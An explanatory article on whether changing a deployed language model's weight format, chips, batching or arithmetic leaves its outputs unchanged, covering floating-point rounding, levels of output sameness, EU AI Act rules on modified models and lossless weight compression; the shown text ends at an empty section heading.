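# Which changes to a deployed AI model's storage format, hardware and inference arithmetic leave its behaviour unchanged

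## What a deployed model computes, and what "unchanged" can mean

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine those predictions. After deployment, engineers often change how the model runs without retraining it, such as by saving the weights in another file format, moving the model to other chips, or processing more requests at once. Whether the model still behaves as it did depends on details of computer arithmetic and on what counts as the same behaviour. The question also has a legal side. According to a 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, such changes cannot substantially alter behaviour, provided the outputs stay the same.

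### From weights to words

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One run of the model, called a forward pass, takes all the tokens so far and produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Most of this computation is multiplying matrices of weights by the numbers that represent the text. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

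*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the vocabulary cut to four words. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The corresponding probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

The software still has to pick a token. Greedy decoding always picks the highest-scoring one, here "all". Random sampling picks tokens according to their probabilities, so it would pick "the" about one time in three. The software can also divide the logits by a setting called temperature before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. Engineers call greedy decoding "temperature 0" because sampling approaches it as the temperature approaches 0. The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the next forward pass on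 the longer text, so one different token changes the input of every later pass.

The weights file is a list of numbers and does not compute anything itself. An inference engine, commonly vLLM, loads the weights, groups requests into batches and calls kernels, which are routines that each carry out one operation on a chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (Fuadi, Tian and colleagues, 2026) separates the weights from their execution by writing the logits as f_v(x; θ), where x is the text, θ the weights, and v a particular execution, with its own hardware, software, kernels, number precision and batching. The textbook function has no v, so Jurafsky and Martin can say that the same context and the same model always give the same greedy text. This is true of the mathematical function, but often false of a running service.

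### Floating-point numbers

The v matters because chips approximate exact numbers with floating-point numbers. These are in base-2 scientific notation, with a sign, an exponent and a string of digits called the mantissa. NVIDIA's guide *Floating-Point Computation* gives the example of −192, which is −1.5 × 2⁷. The chip stores the minus sign, the exponent 7 and the fractional part of 1.5. Exponent bits set how large or small a number can get, and mantissa bits set how many digits it keeps.

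| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Gap between 1 and the next number up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 0.00000012 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | about 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 0.0078 |

Each format has one further bit for the sign. (Some texts give one more mantissa bit than the table does. *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic?*, for instance, has 8 for BF16 and 11 for FP16, because it counts a leading 1 that the chip never stores.)

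Eight billion weights take 32 gigabytes in FP32 and 16 in FP16 or BF16. FP16 is more precise, but BF16 has a wider range, which some models need. Fuadi and colleagues tested Jais 8B, an Arabic-centric model in which one intermediate value reaches about 120,000. That exceeds FP16's maximum, and the FP16 run produced non-finite outputs. BF16 can represent numbers that large, but only coarsely. The gaps between adjacent BF16 values widen as numbers grow, from 0.0078 between 1 and 2 to 0.125 between 16 and 32.

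A result that falls between two representable numbers has to be rounded, normally to the nearest one. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of storing 1.00012 in all three formats. FP32 stores it as roughly 1.00012004, while FP16 and BF16 both round it to exactly 1.

### Why the order of addition matters

Suppose a machine keeps three significant decimal digits. It stores 1000 as 1.00 × 10³, and the next larger number it can store is 1010. If it adds 1000, 4, 4 and 4 in that order, the first addition gives exactly 1004, which it rounds back to 1000. The same happens with the other two 4s, so the total is 1000.

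The same four numbers can also be added in pairs. The first pair, 1000 + 4, again rounds to 1000. The second pair, 4 + 4, is exactly 8. Their sum is 1008, which rounds to 1010. The true total is 1012. Neither calculation contains a mistake, since every addition returned the nearest number the machine can hold. In symbols, with a = 1000 and b = c = 4, (a + b) + c comes to 1000 and a + (b + c) comes to 1010. Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that the grouping can change the result.

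The same thing happens in binary. One example in Yuan and colleagues adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16. Adding the two small numbers first gives a sum just large enough for the total to round up to the next BF16 number after 1, which is 1.0078125. Adding 0.0016 and 1.0 first loses both small numbers to rounding and gives 1. FP32 gives the same bits in either order here, but for 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 the order changes the last place even in FP32. More mantissa bits make the discrepancies smaller and rarer but do not remove them.

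A matrix multiplication consists of many such sums, often with thousands of terms each. Programmers choose the order in which a kernel adds the terms (its reduction order) for speed. NVIDIA lists three ways to compute the dot product of two vectors of four numbers. The first works from left to right, the second does the same with an instruction that rounds once per multiply-and-add instead of twice, and the third sums each half separately and then combines the halves, which suits a parallel chip. All three comply with IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, but they can give slightly different answers.

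Differences of this kind spread to later layers. The matrix units on GPUs already add up BF16 products in FP32, as Fuadi and colleagues explain, but a BF16 model rounds every intermediate value back to BF16 between operations. A tiny discrepancy can push a value across a rounding boundary, so that the next layer's input is off by a whole BF16 step.

### Repeating a run and changing its conditions

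GPUs mostly don't give random results. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, includes a short script that multiplies the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and checks that every result is bitwise identical. A program is run-to-run deterministic if it gives the same bits each time it runs on the same complete input, including the other requests in the batch. The post argues that the forward pass of a typical language model has this property, because the kernels add numbers in a fixed order rather than in the order that parallel threads happen to finish.

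Invariance is a different property. A result is invariant to a condition if it stays the same when that condition changes. A second script in the same post multiplies one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as the first of 2,048 rows. Mathematically, the other rows should not affect the first row's result, but the two results differ by the same amount every time the script runs. The kernel is therefore deterministic but not batch-invariant. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021), a manual page for a widely used machine-learning library, warns of this effect and does not guarantee identical bits across releases or platforms. The problem also occurs on CPUs. Intel's *Numerical Reproducibility* describes special processor modes that make results repeatable bit for bit, but only under certain conditions.

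*LLM-42* (2026) describes how a live server computes together whatever requests it has at the time, so the batch changes from moment to moment, and a user cannot see the other requests in it. Thinking Machines sent one prompt about Richard Feynman to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different texts, which all agreed for the first 102 tokens. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were the same. So with the ordinary kernels, even an unchanged deployment had no single output for this prompt against which to compare the output after a change.

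Run-to-run determinism is of almost no help in judging a change, because it only concerns repeated runs with nothing changed. The results must be invariant to the particular thing that changed, and one kind of invariance does not imply another. *DiFR* (2025) points out that the batch-invariant kernels give identical results only while the model, software and device stay fixed. One of NVIDIA's libraries lets programmers choose whether a summation routine guarantees nothing, the same bits on repeated runs on one GPU, or the same bits on different GPUs.

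Comparing a model's outputs across hardware also requires checking that it received the same input text. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, noticed that Llama 3.2's prompt template inserts the current date, so test runs that crossed midnight gave the model different text on different GPUs. This alone produced divergence of up to 37.6%, which looked like a hardware effect.

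### Four levels of sameness

Take an original deployment and a changed one, and give both the same prompts and the same decoding procedure, down to the length limit and the rule for breaking ties. "Unchanged" can then mean any of four things, from the strongest to the weakest:

1. Bitwise-identical logits. At every step, every logit for every token in the vocabulary is equal in every bit.
2. The same tokens under greedy decoding. Each prompt yields the same text, token for token.
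3. The same output distribution within a stated tolerance. The probabilities of the possible outputs, averaged over the prompts, differ by no more than a set amount. A convenient measure is total variation, half the summed absolute difference between two distributions, which runs from 0 (equal) to 1.
4. The same benchmark scores. The share of test questions that each deployment gets right agrees within a stated margin.

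Level 1 implies level 2. If the logits are equal, the same token has the highest one, so both deployments append that token and start the next pass with the same input, and so on to the end of the text. Level 2 doesn't imply level 1, because greedy decoding depends only on which logit is highest. Raising the 1.2 for "all" to 1.21, for example, doesn't change the text. When Fuadi and colleagues compared Jais 8B on an AMD chip with an NVIDIA reference, only 9.26% of the logits were bit-equal, yet 93.5% of the responses, which averaged 12.5 tokens, were identical. For another model, OLMoE, with responses of 1,024 tokens, only about a third were identical, so a claim of level 2 should state the length of the text.

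Establishing level 1 requires checking the logits, not just the text. *Vosti* (2026) compares the complete logit vectors bit by bit. This involves a lot of data when the two deployments are on different systems. For Fuadi and colleagues, the logits for just 128 responses took up about 13 gigabytes. *BlockLock* (2026) computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of all the logits at each step. Hashes are easy to compare, but a mismatch doesn't show how large the difference was.

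The argument from level 2 to level 3 depends on the decoding procedure. Greedy decoding puts all the probability on a single text for each prompt, so two deployments that produce the same text have the same output distribution and meet any tolerance. But meeting a tolerance above zero does not guarantee the same text. Under greedy decoding, average total variation is the share of prompts whose text changed, so a tolerance of 0.01 allows the text to change for one prompt in a hundred.

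With random sampling, level 2 no longer implies level 3. If a change made all the logits ten times as large, the greedy text would stay the same for every prompt. But in the four-word example, sampling would return "all" 95% of the time instead of 44%, a total variation of about 0.51. Most services sample, so matching greedy text doesn't show that what their users get is unchanged. Level 1 does show this, because equal logits give equal probabilities at any temperature.

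Conversely, a small change in a model's predictions can change the text it produces. Yuan and colleagues give an example from two greedy runs of one model. In one run, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in the other, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. The total variation distance between those two predictions is only about 0.03, which might well be tolerable for a service that samples, but under greedy decoding the texts diverged from that point.

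Anyone setting a tolerance also has to specify whether it applies to a single token or a whole response. If every next-token distribution shifts by 0.0001, the distribution over 1,000-token responses can shift by nearly 0.1.

Level 3 implies level 4 if the tolerance holds on the benchmark's own questions. A model's expected benchmark score is the average probability that its answers count as correct. If two distributions over answers are within a total variation distance of 0.01, that probability differs by at most 0.01, so the expected scores differ by at most one percentage point. Scores from a finite number of samples also include some noise. Level 4 does not imply level 3. If the original model gets questions 1 to 70 out of 100 right and the changed version gets questions 31 to 100 right, both score 70%, but 60 of the verdicts have changed.

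Published work uses other names for these levels. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes "statistical", "task-level" and "bitwise" reproducibility. Its definition of bitwise reproducibility requires only identical tokens or output bytes, which is level 2 here, so the logits may still differ.

The ranked levels only classify a comparison as same or not same, so they are a poor guide to how close a failed comparison came. When Fuadi and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B with the AMD chip's arithmetic in FP32, the output distribution moved closer to the NVIDIA reference. The KL divergence, another measure of distance between distributions, fell from 0.000218 to 0.000130, but the share of identical responses also fell, from 16.4% to 8.6%. Those shares correspond to 21 and 11 responses out of 128, so the drop may be partly chance. An engineer who counted only identical texts would still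 have concluded that the change made the match worse.

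## What the rules on modified models say about identical outputs

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires companies that release a general-purpose model to document it and meet various other duties, so it matters when a modified model counts as a new one. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) examined this question for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*. Their study is the source of the claim that changing a model's storage format, chips or batch size cannot substantially alter its behaviour.

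They don't think there is an objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one. They compare the problem to the ship of Theseus, which keeps its name while its crew replaces every plank. They suggest that regulators could base their decision on how much the model's behaviour has changed, possibly alongside other factors.

The study is advice and has no legal force. Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote it as outside experts, and it carries a disclaimer that its contents are not the Commission's position. It may still have had some influence, since the Joint Research Centre says that the group of experts that produced it and five other studies also informed the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, although those guidelines use a different test.

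### Three changes and two conditions

In section 3.1 of the study, Pacchiardi and colleagues list three changes that cannot lead to "substantially different behaviour and performance". The reason they give is that these changes affect only the structure and algorithms of the model. Two of the three come with a condition:

| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| The format in which a computer stores the model | None |
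| The architecture and hardware of the chips | "without impacting the output" |
| The algorithms that compute the outputs, such as the batch size or vectorised computation (one instruction applied to many numbers at once) | "as long as the results are identical" |

A contrasting list of alterations that do affect behaviour consists of fine-tuning (training the model further), unlearning (removing information from it), pruning (removing parts of it) and quantisation. Pacchiardi and colleagues define quantisation as reducing the numerical precision of the stored weights, and they expect it to make the model perform worse in most cases.

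This definition overlaps with the first row of the table. Most engineers would call saving FP32 weights as BF16 a format conversion. But BF16 keeps fewer digits, so the conversion also rounds most of the weights, which makes it quantisation by the study's definition. The same operation is therefore listed both as a change that cannot alter behaviour and as one that does.

The sensible reading of the first row is that it covers only formats that keep the value of every weight, although the study doesn't state this condition. Someone who converts a model to a 4-bit file and then cites that row as proof that nothing changed would be misusing it.

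Pacchiardi and colleagues also say that some techniques do not directly modify the underlying model, including better prompts, access to tools, and different ways of sampling from the model's predictions. Some of these have large effects on what users read. For instance, lowering the temperature can shift the probabilities far more than rounding differences between two chips normally would. Pacchiardi and colleagues put steering in this group too, although it changes the model's intermediate values during a forward pass.

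So the study implicitly applies two tests. Changes to chips and algorithms must leave the output the same. Changes to sampling and prompts must only leave the model itself unaltered, and can affect the output by any amount. An engineer who moves a service to new chips and changes its sampling settings on the same day needs to assess the two changes separately, because the second would pass the study's test regardless of its effect.

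### What the condition settles

If a model's behaviour consists of its outputs, then by definition any change that leaves its outputs identical also leaves its behaviour identical. This holds for any type of change, including retraining that happened to produce the same outputs as before. Pacchiardi and colleagues may well think that chip and batching changes usually leave outputs identical, but they report no measurements of either.

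A change that alters some outputs fails the condition, but Pacchiardi and colleagues do not say that it creates a new model. They point out elsewhere that a model with some randomness will sometimes give different outputs for the same input, and that minor average changes may not be enough to call two models different. They want a threshold for this but leave it to policymakers to set. A deployment that fails the condition can't automatically be treated as the same model, so someone has to measure how much its behaviour changed.

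The condition is also vague about what has to be identical, including which prompts the outputs must match on. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵¹ possible ten-token prompts, so nobody can check them all. Showing that outputs match on every prompt, rather than only on those tested, requires an argument about the arithmetic, for instance that both deployments perform the same operations on the same numbers in the same order.

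A requirement of identical outputs must also account for running conditions, because the unmodified service in the Thinking Machines experiment did not always return the same text for the same prompt. If "identical" means identical under all ordinary conditions, that service would fail the requirement before any change, and no modified version could pass. A usable requirement has to either hold the batch fixed in both deployments or allow for the variation that existed before the change.

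The study also doesn't specify which of the four levels of sameness it means. The "results" of an algorithm are most naturally the numbers it computes, which would be level 1, bitwise-identical logits. The "output" of a chip could mean those numbers or the text that reaches the user, which would be level 2 under greedy decoding. Most of Jais 8B's responses in the AMD and NVIDIA comparison described earlier would pass at level 2 but fail at level 1.

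The study's executive summary includes a requirement missing from the list in section 3.1: Pacchiardi and colleagues describe more efficient algorithms as leaving behaviour unchanged if they keep "a similar pace of interaction with humans or the environment". A chip that runs twice as fast produces the same text in half the time, which is merely convenient in a chat window. But a model that places trades or controls a machine could take twice as many actions in an hour, leaving its surroundings less time to respond to each one. For such systems, identical outputs may not be enough for identical behaviour.

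### High-risk systems

The AI Act has its own concept of a "substantial modification", but it applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A system is the whole product built around a model. Before putting one on the market, its provider carries out a conformity assessment, which is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 3(23), which Pacchiardi and colleagues quote, a later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

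Outputs aren't part of this test, so identical outputs alone don't show that a system still complies. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems include keeping logs and protecting the system against attacks. If an operator moves a system to servers with weaker security, the system may stop complying even though the model returns exactly the same bits as before.

Conversely, a change that alters outputs may not be a substantial modification if the provider planned for it in the initial assessment. For instance, the provider could state in that assessment that the system runs on either of two chips, and show that it meets the accuracy requirements on both. Moving from one chip to the other would then not be a substantial modification, even if some answers changed.

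Recital 128 appears much stricter. (A recital explains the reasoning behind a law but creates no duties by itself.) It says a system should count as new, and undergo a new assessment, whenever a change may affect its compliance, and it gives "change of operating system or software architecture" as examples. These examples are more plausibly read as changes whose effect on compliance the provider ought to check. Requiring a new assessment after every change of operating system seems too strict, since it would catch changes that have no effect on any requirement, and Article 3(23) requires that compliance is in fact affected.

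This is still quite different from the JRC list, which treats changes to the machinery that runs a model as harmless. The two are compatible because Pacchiardi and colleagues ask whether a model behaves differently, while the recital concerns whether an entire system still complies with the law. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that the high-risk test carries over to general-purpose models, which have no "intended purpose" that a change could modify.

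Article 43(4) contains an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. A new chip or number format is not learning, so an operator can't rely on the wording of this exception. But the words "foreseen or planned" in Article 3(23) offer much the same opportunity to any provider who thinks ahead. How broadly to draw the initial assessment is therefore a strategic choice, as CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out. (CERRE, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, is a research organisation whose members include Apple and Microsoft.)

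One of CERRE's hypothetical cases shows a limit of planning changes in advance. A hospital uses an AI system to estimate each patient's risk before surgery. Its scores feed a second system, which suggests doses of anaesthetic, and a third, which sets off an alarm if a patient deteriorates on the ward. The first system's provider recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, and its scores become more accurate. This is probably not a substantial modification. But the other two systems now receive scores in a different range from the one their providers tested, and the alarm may work less well even though nobody changed it.

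CERRE's example involves new data, but a change of number format or chip could have a similar effect if it moved a score across an alarm threshold. If the first system still returns the same scores at the same speed, the change cannot affect the systems that depend on it, and nobody needs to test them again.

These rules do not yet apply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The Act's core requirements did not change, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. Systems in service before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains. An operator that replaces an older system's chips in, say, 2029 may therefore also have to determine whether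 new hardware is a significant change in design.

Official guidance does not yet answer questions like this one. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover which systems are high-risk, not what counts as modifying them. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still working on guidelines about substantial modification, according to CERRE. Those would be the obvious place to cover chips, batching and quantisation.

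### General-purpose models and the compute threshold

The main text on general-purpose models is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. Their implications for a change to a model depend first on who makes it.

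If the original provider changes a model, it still counts as the same model. The Commission lists quantisation among the techniques that make it hard to decide whether a changed model is a new one. It therefore treats everything the provider does after the start of the main training run as part of a single model's lifecycle. A provider that releases a 4-bit version of its own model has not released a new model, however differently that version behaves. The provider must still keep its documentation up to date. If the model is one of the most advanced, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk", the provider must also keep assessing and reducing those risks.

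If another company makes the change, that company may become the provider of the modified model and take on a provider's duties. In the Commission's view, this happens only when the modified model differs significantly from the original in generality, capability or systemic risk. This is a test of what the model does, much like the approach in the JRC study. But the Commission adds an "indicative criterion" that is easier to apply, which is that the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model.

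Quantisation comes nowhere near this. For many language models, the Commission estimates training computation with the formula

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters (roughly, the weights) and D is the number of training tokens. One of its examples is a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, which gives about 3.7 × 10²³ operations. A company that modified this model would meet the criterion at about 1.2 × 10²³ operations.

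If the company rounds every weight to 4 bits, even a generous estimate of ten operations per weight gives a total of 1.7 × 10¹⁰ operations, about seven trillion times too few. Some quantisation methods also run sample text through the model to work out how best to round. A forward pass takes about two operations per weight for each token, so a million tokens would add 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations. The total would still be about 36 million times too small.

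Even these operations arguably don't count, because for models without systemic risk the Commission counts only computation that contributes directly to parameter updates, and running sample text does not obviously do that. In a table of possible measures, Pacchiardi and colleagues mark computation as not applicable to quantisation. The only measure they mark as applicable is the strength of the quantisation, such as the number of bits that remain. However, they contradict the table in their text, where they write that the computation measure applies to every alteration on their list.

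The compute criterion therefore treats an 8-bit version that nobody could tell apart from the original the same as a 2-bit version that can barely write a sentence, because making either one takes far less computation than the threshold. Moving the model to a new chip also falls below the threshold, whether or not the outputs stay the same, because it uses no training computation.

The criterion is only indicative, and the European Commission says that each case needs its own assessment. A company that badly damaged a model by quantising it could therefore still count as having changed its capabilities significantly. But the Commission is less careful in its *General FAQ*, where it says that companies become providers specifically when they use more than a third of the original training computation. I expect most companies to read the FAQ, and anyone who relied on it would conclude that quantisation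 never makes a company a provider.

A better defence of the compute criterion is that most of a provider's duties would make little sense for quantisation. Two of them, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, would cover only the data used for the modification, and quantisation uses little or none. The duty to inform customers would still be useful, because one of the Commission's reasons for its threshold is that a change in a model's properties may matter to companies that build products on it, and this is also true of changes caused by quantisation. A company that builds on a hosted model would want to know that the host had switched to a 4-bit version, but the compute criterion doesn't require the host to tell it.

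Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose narrowing the gap by combining a compute threshold with a check on whether the modification introduces new risks or worsens existing ones. Quantisation could then count as a substantial modification even though it takes very little compute. But they don't apply the idea to the changes at issue here. Their table of ways to customise a model ranges from writing prompts to training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, and has no entry for quantisation or hardware.

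Hacker and Holweg advise keeping the original version of a model, so that anyone investigating a harmful output can test whether the original would have produced it too. They have fine-tuning and similar customisation in mind, but a company that quantises a model or moves it to new chips has the same reason to keep the old deployment for comparison.

The Commission's guidelines cover only the AI Act, not liability for harm. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a general-purpose model becomes its "manufacturer" under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, and may be liable for its defects. They want both laws to define substantial modification in the same way. Until a court or legislator settles the matter, a company can't be sure that staying below the compute threshold protects it if its quantised version causes harm.

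## Storage changes that keep every weight's value

A change of storage format (the first row of the JRC list) is lossless if every weight in the new file equals the original bit for bit after both are converted to a common format. FP32 works as the common format for 16-bit weights because it can represent every BF16 and FP16 value exactly.

### Containers, byte order and wider numbers

A model file is mostly raw numbers with a directory in front. In the widely used safetensors format, specified on docs.rs, this directory is a header that lists each tensor (a matrix or other block of weights) with its number format, shape and position. Moving a model to another container format copies the weights' bytes and rewrites the directory. Splitting a large file into several only changes which file holds which tensor. Both changes are lossless, but they alter the file's hash, so a different hash doesn't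 show that any weight has changed.

Computers also differ in which byte of a number they store first. In BF16, 1.5 consists of the bytes 3F and C0 in hexadecimal. Reversing them is harmless if the loader accounts for the order. A loader that doesn't would read 1.5 as −2.984375. This error affects almost every weight and normally produces gibberish, so it is easy to notice.

Widening BF16 to FP32 is lossless too. The two formats use the same layout for the sign and exponent bits, so the converter adds 16 zeros to the end of the mantissa. The file doubles in size, but the weights gain no precision. Converting back to BF16 is lossless only because those 16 bits are all zeros.

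A conversion can also preserve every value but put some in the wrong place, for example by swapping a matrix's rows and columns. Checking only that the two files contain the same numbers would miss this, so the comparison has to match weights by tensor name and position.

### How lossless compression works

BF16 wastes space on exponents. It uses 8 bits for each one, enough for 256 different values. An exponent gives a weight's size to within a factor of two, and most weights in a model are of similar size, so a few exponents cover most of them. In *ZipServ*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 3,875 weight matrices from four model families. Seven consecutive exponents, which span a factor of 128 in size, covered 97.1% of the weights on average.

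A Huffman code saves this space by giving common values short codes and rare values long ones. Suppose a model uses only four exponents. Half of its weights have exponent A, a quarter have B, and an eighth each have C and D. The code could be 0 for A, 10 for B, 110 for C and 111 for D. No code is the beginning of another, so the string 0101100 can only decode to A, B, C, A. The average length is 1.75 bits, and the decoder recovers every exponent exactly.

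Real models use more exponents, but the principle is the same. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, found that only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occur. The entropy of the exponents, which is the lowest average length that any such code can reach, was about 2.6 bits. *NeuralZip* (2026) measured 2.69 to 3.35 bits. The sign and mantissa are close to random, so compressing them would save almost nothing. Adding their 8 bits to roughly 3 for the exponent gives about 11 bits per weight instead of 16.

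Compression is lossless only relative to a particular original. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes ECF8, which compresses 8-bit weights without changing their values. Rounding a BF16 model to 8 bits and then applying ECF8 therefore preserves the 8-bit weights but not the original BF16 weights. "Statistically lossless" in the paper's title is a looser standard that allows the weights to change.

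### DFloat11

Zhang and colleagues' format, DFloat11, stores the Huffman-coded exponents in one array and the unchanged signs and mantissas in another. Before the GPU computes a layer, a kernel restores that layer's weights to BF16. The GPU multiplies with them and discards them.

Codes of varying length are hard to decode in parallel on a GPU, because a thread has no direct way to find where its first code begins or how many weights come before it. DFloat11 solves the first problem by storing a starting offset for each thread. To solve the second, each thread decodes its portion twice. The first pass counts the thread's weights, and the counts from all the threads determine where each one writes its weights in the second pass.

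Across 15 models, the compressed versions were between 67.9% and 71.8% of their original size. Llama-3.1-8B shrank from 16.06 to 11.24 gigabytes, and Llama-3.1-405B shrank from 812 to 551 gigabytes, small enough to fit on one server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs.

The effect on speed depends on whether the uncompressed model would fit in GPU memory. When it didn't fit and Zhang and colleagues had to keep part of it in the computer's main memory, DFloat11 was 1.85 to 38.8 times as fast. When the uncompressed model does fit, decompression adds the same amount of time to every forward pass, which matters less with large batches. Fan and colleagues tested existing lossless methods on model layers running on one GPU and found that decompression took 1.56 to 3.44 times as long as the computation that used the weights.

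Zhang and colleagues decompressed the weights of all 15 models and found them bit-for-bit identical to the originals. They also ran four benchmarks on two of the models, and the compressed and original versions had the same scores to the last printed digit. The weight comparison is much stronger evidence that the format is lossless, since different weights can easily produce the same score. Zhang and colleagues also say that the outputs are bit-for-bit identical. This follows from identical weights if the same kernels do the multiplication, which is plausible because DFloat11 restores ordinary BF16 matrices first.

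### A 12-bit format for experts

A fixed-length code takes slightly more space but is much easier to decode. *IsoMoE* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one for mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many sub-networks (experts) and use only a few for each token. These models are often too big for one GPU, so the CPU computes some of the experts from main memory. The CPU's speed depends mostly on how many bytes it has to read.

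Each BF16 weight consists of two bytes. IsoMoE, which takes its codes from an earlier project called Glyd, treats them as follows:

1. It keeps the low byte, which contains the last exponent bit and all seven mantissa bits.
2. It replaces the high byte, which contains the sign and the other seven exponent bits, with a 4-bit code. One bit is the sign. The other three give the distance of those exponent bits from a base value chosen for the matrix.
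3. If a weight's exponent is out of reach of three bits, a side table stores the original high bytes of the 64-weight segment that contains it.

This comes to about 12.1 bits per weight, or 76% of the original size. DFloat11 compresses more, but a CPU has to decode its Huffman codes one at a time. With Huffman and similar codes, the CPU computed experts at 0.59 to 1.07 times its BF16 speed. With the 12-bit codes, arranged in the order the CPU uses them, it ran at 1.35 times its BF16 speed. When all the experts were on the CPU, the whole system generated tokens 1.16 to 1.34 times as fast as it did with BF16 experts.

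IsoMoE has better evidence of identical outputs than DFloat11. Gu and colleagues built IsoMoE on the KTransformers engine and compared it with KTransformers computing the original BF16 experts on the CPU. For a Qwen3 model, the two produced identical text on all 16 problems, and the longest output ran to 32,264 tokens. For two other models, the logits and a hash of each layer's output matched at every step. These results show level 1 sameness on the prompts tested, with the hardware, software and batch held fixed.

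### From BF16 to FP16

Converting weights from BF16 to FP16 can change their values. Both formats have 16 bits, but FP16 has three more mantissa bits and 5 exponent bits instead of 8, so it covers a smaller range. A normal BF16 value (one with the implicit leading 1) is certain to convert exactly only if its magnitude is between 2⁻¹⁷ and 65,280.

The lower limit comes from the spacing of the smallest FP16 numbers, which are all multiples of 2⁻²⁴. BF16 has seven mantissa bits, so BF16 numbers between 2⁻¹⁷ and 2⁻¹⁶ are also multiples of 2⁻²⁴. Between 2⁻¹⁸ and 2⁻¹⁷, BF16 numbers are multiples of 2⁻²⁵, so converting them to FP16 rounds every second one. The upper limit is the largest BF16 number that does not exceed FP16's maximum of 65,504.

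| BF16 weight | After conversion to FP16 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | exact |
| 129 × 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.00000769) | 129 × 2⁻²⁴ | exact |
| 64.5 × 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.00000384) | 64 × 2⁻²⁴ | rounded |
| 2⁻²⁶ (about 0.000000015) | 0 | lost |
| 65,280 | 65,280 | exact |
| 65,536 | infinity | overflow |

Weights above 65,280 would be very unusual, but tiny weights are common. If the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 2.4 million of them would be smaller than 2⁻¹⁷. Rounding would change each of these by at most 0.00000003, so the effect on the outputs would probably be very small. The conversion would still fail the test, so an engineer couldn't use the test to argue that the logits must be the same.

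An engineer can easily check whether a particular model converts exactly by converting it, widening both versions to FP32 and counting the weights that differ. If none differ, the conversion was lossless for that model, even though it isn't lossless in general.

The opposite conversion, from FP16 to BF16, changes far more weights. Every finite FP16 value fits within BF16's range, but BF16 stores three fewer mantissa bits, which makes FP16 eight times as precise (*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, 2025). If the last three bits of the FP16 weights are effectively random, only one weight in eight has zeros in all three and survives exactly. The rest change by up to about 0.4%, and converting the file back to FP16 doesn't restore them.

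### Which file is the original

When a developer has several files of the same model, the most precise one is not always the right one to compare with. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, studied reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and the training software adjusts the weights according to how well the answers score. The software keeps the weights in FP32 but generates the answers with a BF16 copy. Neighbouring BF16 values are roughly 1/128 of a weight's size apart, so changes much smaller than this mostly disappear in the copy. They still build up in the FP32 file but do not affect the answers being scored.

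In one case, Gao and Gao saved the FP32 file of a small Qwen3 model in both BF16 and FP16. The BF16 version solved 58.5% of the problems in HumanEval+, a coding benchmark, while the FP16 version solved 16.5% and gave responses almost five times as long. The FP16 weights were closer to the FP32 weights, but the BF16 version was the one tested during training.

This was an extreme example. Gao and Gao checked nine training runs, and two ended with a gap of at least 12 points between the FP32 file and its BF16 copy. They tested no model above 4 billion parameters. Still, it would be safer to define the original as the weights that the existing service loads, because those are the ones whose behaviour people have seen.

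### Equal weights, different logits

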